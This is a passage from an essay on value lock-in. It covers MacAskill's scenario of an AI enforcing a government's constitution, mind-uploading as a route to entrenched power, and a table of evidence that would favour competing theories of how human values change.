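He describes how a dominant government could do it. The government writes a constitution, trains an AI to understand and enforce it, and gives that AI control of the police and army, including the power to stop anyone building a rival force. It stores copies of the AI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As newer versions learn and change, officials reload the original to check that the newer ones still have the same goals. For as long as the government lasts, officials can also ask the original what the constitution meant, as if Americans could still ask James Madison about theirs.

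Immortality offers another route to lock-in. Had Stalin been able to upload his mind and copy it, he could have filled the Politburo, police and army with himself. Leaders would not need this technology at the start. A government that can secure its position for ten years may use that time to find a way to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

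MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Part of his case is that artificial general intelligence could arrive soon. In 2025 he cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of it arriving by 2045.

People who see lock-in coming could also try to prevent it, for instance by keeping power divided. But someone who believes their values are right may think it reckless to leave them open to change, and their opponents may think the same about their own. If one side then wins, future values will depend less on moral truth, energy or wealth than on who won and what they happened to believe.

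### What would count as evidence

The accounts differ enough for future events to favour some over others.

| Account | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People discover moral truth | People and AIs with very different starting values reach the same unexpected conclusions and make sacrifices for them | They disagree more the longer they reflect |
| Human values converge on CEV | People from different cultures agree after long reflection, even if AIs with other starting values do not | People with the same facts and plenty of time settle into lasting camps |
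| Values follow energy capture, as Noosphere89 applies the theory | Support for equality falls wherever economies stop needing workers, even among people who stay rich | Support for equality survives for generations where hardly anyone works |
| Values follow wealth and security | Support for autonomy rises where people share the wealth from AI and falls where they lose their incomes | Secure people turn toward hierarchy, or people who stay poor remain liberal for generations |
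| Selection favours expansion | Groups with few scruples keep gaining territory from cautious ones | Cautious groups expand just as fast |

Agreement between AIs could be misleading. Systems that learn from much the same human writing may agree because they share a source, just as people in different countries may wear neckties because they copied one another. Agreement would be much better evidence if the systems had learned from different material and their makers had not trained them toward particular moral answers.

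Evidence about energy and wealth should come sooner, because some economies will probably need fewer workers before others do. Researchers could compare places where citizens share the gains with places where they don't. Oil states are a rough early example, since their governments can raise a lot of money without much work from most citizens. But these states still rely on foreign workers, and their religious and political histories make them hard to compare with other rich countries.

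An early lock-in could end these tests. If a government fixed its citizens' values while energy use and wealth continued to grow, historians could not find out how those values would otherwise have changed.
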